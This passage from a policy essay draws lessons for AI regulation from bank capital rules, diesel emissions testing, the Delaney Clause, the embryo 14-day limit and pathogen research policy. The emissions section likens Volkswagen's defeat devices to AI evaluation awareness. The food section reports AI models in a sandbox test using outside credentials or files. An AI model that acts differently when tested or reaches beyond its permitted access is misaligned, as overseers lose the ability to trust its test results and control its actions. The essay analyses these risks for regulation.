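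They tested the idea on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, these 37 had leverage ratios averaging 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

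Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, studied 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed in the financial crisis. A rule that flagged every bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15 percent would have caught 74 percent of the failures (31 banks) and wrongly flagged 35 percent of the survivors (26 banks), a difference of 39 percentage points. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio gave a difference of only about 22 points. They chose both cutoffs after the crisis, using data from the same banks, so both would probably do somewhat worse in another crisis.

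Ignoring information can improve a prediction because a model's errors have more than one source. Expected error is the square of the model's bias, plus its variance, plus noise that no model can remove. A simple model has more bias than a complex one because it leaves things out, but it has less variance because it has fewer numbers to estimate. With little data, those estimates change a lot from one sample to the next. In an example from Aikman and colleagues, statisticians fit curves to 30 noisy readings of London's temperatures in 2000 and use them to predict the whole year. A cubic curve predicts best, and a quadratic, though too simple to be right, still predicts better than a curve of degree 10.

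The same thing happened when they simulated banks' losses on corporate loans. A bank that estimated risk from the previous five years let its capital shrink during calm periods and had too little when the next wave of defaults came. It ran out of capital about ten times as often as regulators intended. Under the simpler Basel rules, a typical bank never ran out, though it also had to hold more capital. When the researchers scaled one of the simple schedules to require the same capital on average, it still did better than the five-year model.

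Detailed measures did better in some samples. Haldane and Madouros studied about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. They found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. They suggested that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work, or that American banks may have met their required minimum leverage ratio and then bought riskier assets. In the simulations, detailed models also did better on the riskiest loans. Banks ran out of capital in about 6 percent of years with the model and 30 percent under Basel I, although the model required far more capital.

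Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found evidence for the second explanation among 76 large banks. The risk-weighted ratio was a better predictor than the leverage ratio in North America, where regulators had already limited leverage, but a worse one elsewhere. This fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once it becomes a target. The regions may also have faced different risks.

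| Sample | Banks | Failures | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Madouros, large banks worldwide | About 100 | 37 | Leverage ratio |
| Haldane and Madouros, insured American banks | About 8,500 | 442 | Risk-weighted ratio |
| Aikman and colleagues, large banks in 25 countries | 116 | 42 | Leverage ratio |
| Buckmann and colleagues, outside North America | Part of 76 | Not stated | Leverage ratio |
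| Buckmann and colleagues, North America | Part of 76 | Not stated | Risk-weighted ratio |

These studies are not independent, because they cover the same crisis and many of the same banks, and the economist Sujit Kapadia worked on two of them and on the research behind the third. The large-bank study also compared the leverage ratio with a simpler measure than the debate about complexity suggests. In 2006 the banks in Aikman and colleagues' sample still reported their capital under Basel I, which used a few broad categories. Nobody has tested the leverage ratio in this way against the millions of calculations required by later rules.

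Critics of the leverage ratio reply that it encourages banks to hold riskier assets. If a bank needs $5 of capital for any $100 loan, it may as well make the loan that pays more, which is usually the riskier one. American regulators accepted this argument in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), which took effect in April 2026. They changed the leverage requirement for the largest banks so that it would serve as a backstop to risk-weighted rules and less often determine how much capital a bank held.

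A leverage ratio does lead banks to take more risk, but the effect seems to be small. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, studied European banks before and after regulators announced a minimum leverage ratio at the end of 2009. Banks below the minimum increased their risk-weighted assets, as a share of all assets, by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. The extra capital more than made up for this. Estimated chances of distress fell even when the researchers assumed that banks took on three times as much additional risk. But these banks also had to obey risk-weighted rules, which limited how much risk they could add, so the result supports a leverage ratio only in combination with those rules.

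Buckmann and colleagues also found that the leverage ratio alone did as well as a combination of the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of how much of a bank's funding was stable, provided regulators were content to catch fewer than 80 percent of failures. Above that, the combination gave fewer false alarms. To catch 85 percent of failures using leverage alone, regulators would have had to flag every bank with a leverage ratio below 5 percent. With all three measures, they could have set the leverage cutoff at 4.15 percent.

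Legislators can't yet choose a cutoff for AI this way, because they have no list of past catastrophes to base it on. Thin capital also directly makes a bank more likely to fail, whereas a large training run makes a model more capable without making it misaligned. The banking evidence favors a crude measure of the right thing over a refined estimate from too little data. That gives some support to crude limits on capability, but not to rules that depend on measuring alignment, because nobody has even a crude measure of it.

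Even the leverage ratio did only modestly well by the standards of the sorting condition. In the earlier example with 1,000 AI models, a test that caught 74 percent of dangerous models with 35 percent false alarms would produce a loss of 863*B* when *H* = 100*B*, slightly less than the 980*B* from blocking everything. When *H* was 10*B* or 1,000*B*, a regulator would lose less by ignoring the test.

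### Car emissions

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage people's lungs. Europe and the United States set precise limits and tested cars against them in a laboratory. American law also required a federal certificate for every car sold, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The test followed a standard routine so that results would be comparable, but the routine also made the test easy to recognize.

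Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Researchers noticed the difference when they drove the cars with portable measuring instruments. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to larger settlements over the cars.

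Volkswagen was not the only offender. Europe's limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer, but ICCT, a research group that studies vehicle emissions, put the average on the road at 400 to 560. ICCT's *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars* (2023) found suspicious levels in at least 77 percent of official tests of diesels approved before on-road testing began. A suspicious level suggests that a car has a prohibited device but doesn't prove it. According to TU Dresden (2025), emissions from new diesels rose for a long time as the legal limits became stricter.

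Regulators responded by making the test harder to recognize. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, the legal term for such software. Since September 2017, new models in Europe have also had to pass a test on the road. At first they could emit 168 milligrams per kilometer, 2.1 times the laboratory limit, with a planned cut to 120 milligrams two years later. Although the road limit was more lenient than the laboratory limit that manufacturers had supposedly been meeting, emissions fell substantially, according to JRC, the European Commission's research center. TU Dresden credits the new test with finally bringing diesel cars into line, based on measurements of passing cars across Europe.

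The fix was slow and incomplete. The Commission had been working on road tests since 2007, a decade before they became compulsory. ICCT warned that the new test left out some ordinary driving situations. Most of the older cars still have high emissions, and ICCT (2025) estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspected defeat devices remain on European roads.

Evaluation awareness poses the same problem for AI tests, except that a model may learn to recognize a test without an engineer planning it. Regulators could fix the car test by measuring emissions on the road, because NOx is the same substance there as in the laboratory. No instrument can measure an equivalent quantity for misalignment, even in records of real use. As with drugs, regulators could also accept the risk of learning from cars that people were already using.

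### Carcinogens in food

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned food additives at any dose if they were found to cause cancer in people or animals. Regulators did not have to weigh benefits or estimate a safe dose, which was reasonable at the time because scientists had no accepted way to make that estimate.

The law became stricter as chemistry improved. Chemists had once measured residues in parts per million, but they learned to detect parts per billion, so a ban on any amount could apply to traces a thousand times smaller without a vote in Congress. Toxicologists also fed animals very high doses and found that more and more substances caused tumors. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin after studies in rats. Dieters and diabetics objected, and Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress dropped the label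 in 2000, after government scientists concluded that saccharin was not a likely cause of cancer in people.

The FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks. Under a similar clause for color additives, it approved two cosmetic dyes, one of which carried an estimated lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used that dye, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.013. A federal appeals court still ruled against the FDA in 1987, because Congress had allowed no exceptions.

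The clause could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while older, riskier ones, approved before anyone tested them properly, stayed in use. In 1987, the National Research Council examined 28 pesticides and estimated that applying the same negligible-risk standard to old and new products would remove 98 percent of their cancer risk. After another court insisted on the literal rule in 1992, growers faced losing many common pesticides.

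Congress unanimously removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996. Regulators must now find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from residues, which for cancer has usually meant a lifetime risk of around one in a million. The clause still covers food additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes tumors in male rats through a mechanism that the agency said does not occur in people.

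A law that allowed no misaligned behavior would probably have the same problems as the food additive rule. It would have blocked every model in Anthropic's sandbox test, because even the best-behaved Claude model sometimes used outside credentials or files. It would also become stricter as tests improved. In 1996, Congress could replace "none" with "very little" because toxicologists had learned to estimate how cancer risk changes with dose. Legislators can't do the same for alignment, because AI researchers can't yet estimate how the risk of a catastrophe changes with the rate of misbehavior in a test.

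### Embryos and the 14-day limit

A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended in 1984 that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990, and at least a dozen countries adopted the same limit. At about that age the embryo develops the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body will form, and can no longer split into twins.

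The committee knew that development is gradual and that it could have defended a slightly different number of days. It wanted a limit that scientists could follow and the public could trust. An inspector can check a limit in days against a laboratory's records without a theory of when a human life begins to matter.

The limit held for decades, but for most of that time scientists could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week, so it stopped nobody. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments because of the limit. Pressure to change it followed within a few years. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer experiments off its list of prohibited work and recommended that committees review them case by case, if the public supported this. The Health Council of the Netherlands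 proposed a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator recommended the same in 2024, though only Parliament can change the British limit.

Scientists can also do related research that the limit may not cover. In 2023 they used stem cells, without egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble an embryo of about 14 days. Most laws' definitions of an embryo leave the status of these models unclear. The models are the fastest-moving area of the science, and a voluntary British code published in 2024 sets no single number of days for them. Instead, a committee judges each project and agrees on an end point.

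Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can take some encouragement from this history. People accepted an arbitrary line because they chose it before anyone could reach it, so no laboratory had to give anything up. Legislators would have the same advantage if they drew a line for AI beyond what companies can build today. A low limit on training compute would be harder to sustain, since many companies have already passed it and have billions of dollars at stake. The 14-day limit also differs in purpose, because it marks what the public is willing to permit. Setting it slightly wrong would not kill anyone, since an embryo on day 15 is no threat to people outside the laboratory, whereas an AI limit that is slightly too high could fail completely.

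### Hazardous pathogen research

Research on dangerous viruses can help countries prepare for a pandemic, but it can also cause one if a virus escapes or somebody misuses the results. In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped funding certain experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them continue. This suggests that the original definition covered much work that officials had not meant to stop, though permission to continue doesn't prove that a project was harmless.

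The Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. Agencies had to refer a project if they reasonably anticipated that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen. Experts would weigh the project's benefits against its risks, but they reviewed only a handful of projects in the years that followed. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the department had given agencies no standard for deciding what was "reasonably anticipated". Few referrals could therefore mean that little dangerous research was going on or that agencies were not recognizing it.

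The White House published a broader policy in May 2024, with two categories of research and more responsibility for the institutions that carry it out. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", again with a new definition, and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. By then, scientists had worked under or prepared for four definitions in 11 years. A laboratory planning a five-year project could not know which rules would apply when it finished.

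This case is the closest to AI, because officials must predict the result of something nobody has done yet. They must also weigh uncertain benefits against an unlikely catastrophe that could spread worldwide, as the FRONTIER Act's assessors would. Biologists have the advantage of agreeing on which properties make a virus dangerous, yet they still couldn't settle on a definition. The government also had a simple means of control, since most of these scientists depended on its grants. The policies largely didn't cover privately funded laboratories, and control through grants would largely miss AI developers too, because they don't need federal money to train a model.

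### When each kind of rule did better

| Field | Rule | What officials checked | Result | Closest AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Minimum leverage ratio | Capital as a share of assets | Would have caught 74% of failures, with 35% false alarms | Limit on training compute |
| Car emissions | Precise NOx limit | Exhaust during a known routine | Up to 40 times the limit on American roads | Fixed test of alignment |
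| Food additives | No carcinogens at any dose | Whether a substance caused cancer in people or animals | Partly repealed after 38 years | Ban on any misaligned behavior |
| Embryo research | 14-day limit | The embryo's age | Little pressure until scientists neared it in 2016 | Ban on systems nobody can build yet |
| Pathogen research | Pauses and case-by-case review | The expected result of an experiment | Four definitions in 11 years | Weighing of benefit against risk |

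Five hand-picked cases can't prove a general pattern, and legislators in each field had different aims. Still, the simple rules did well when they measured something important or were easy to obey. The leverage ratio worked because it measured something that directly affects whether a bank survives, at a time when there was too little data to estimate anything finer. The embryo limit measured nothing so useful, but scientists could obey it with little sacrifice for a generation. The Delaney Clause ignored the dose, which largely determines the danger, and became harder to obey as laboratory methods improved.

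Detailed measures did better where officials had many similar cases with known outcomes, as with the thousands of small American banks. They also did better once scientists could estimate the size of a risk, as with pesticides after 1996. Regulators specified the emissions limit for diesel cars to the milligram, but the detail didn't help because they measured emissions in the wrong place. Case-by-case review of pathogen research let experts consider each project, but it depended on agencies to recognize which projects to send them.

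Simple rules also tend to outlast the conditions that justified them. Congress took 38 years to repeal part of the Delaney Clause, and by then hardly anyone defended how it applied to pesticides. The delay kept some useful products off the market. Europe took ten years to introduce road tests for cars, which let millions of dirty cars onto its roads. How much damage a delay does depends on whether the original rule was too strict or too lax.

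Banking and car regulators ended up combining measures that fail in different ways. A bank can satisfy a leverage ratio by buying riskier assets, but that raises its risk-weighted requirement. It can satisfy the risk-weighted ratio by underestimating its risks, but the leverage ratio ignores those estimates. Manufacturers likewise have to pass tests both in the laboratory, where conditions are the same for every car, and on the road, where a car is less able to detect that it is being tested.
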